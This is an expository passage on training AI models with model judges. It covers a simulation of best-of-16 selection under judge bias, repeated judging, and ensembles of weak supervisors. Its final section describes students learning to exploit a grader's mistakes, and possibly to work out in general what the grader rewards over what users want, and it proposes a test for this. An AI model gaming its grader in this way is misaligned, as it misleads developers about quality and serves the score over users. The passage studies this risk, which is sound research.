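Suppose a model writes 16 answers, and the judge picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias that affects every judgment of that answer, and a random error that differs each time. All three are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging several judgments gives these results:

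| Judgments per answer | Average score of the chosen answer | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.06 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 1.18 |
| 32 | 2.52 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 2.50 | 1.25 |

A perfect judge would choose an answer with an average quality of 1.77. Using 32 judgments instead of one improves the label by about a fifth, and using more adds almost nothing. Half of the chosen answer's score is then bias. The score also falls as the labels improve, so a developer who watched only the score would conclude that the labels were getting worse.

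Repeated judging improved the student in experiments by Qi and colleagues, and self-criticism did the same in experiments by Wu and Raghunathan. Both teams had known answers, so they could measure the improvement independently of the judge. With essays or plans, a developer has to rely on people to measure improvement, or on another model, which may share the judge's biases.

Using different judges should reduce the biases they do not share. *EnsemW2S* (2025) reports that combining several weak models produced better supervision for a stronger student, including on types of data that differed from the training set. The weak models had learned from labels that people could provide, so this method also starts from human judgment.

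### Learning to please the grader

*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues that a student trained against a model's judgments has an incentive to exploit that model's mistakes, because doing so earns a higher reward. The student can do this without being clever or planning to deceive anyone, because training makes flawed answers more common if they happen to get high scores. KataGo's opponent found the ring trap in a similar way, by playing against a fixed program until something worked.

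A student could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards. To test for this, researchers could teach a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, then observe which it does. Repeating the test at different stages of training would show whether training makes the model more likely to do what the grader rewards.

Such a test would not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers would have to teach the model about the conflict. But if a model that makes its own labels had this tendency, extra time to think could make those labels worse, because the model could use it to work out which answers the grader would rate highly.
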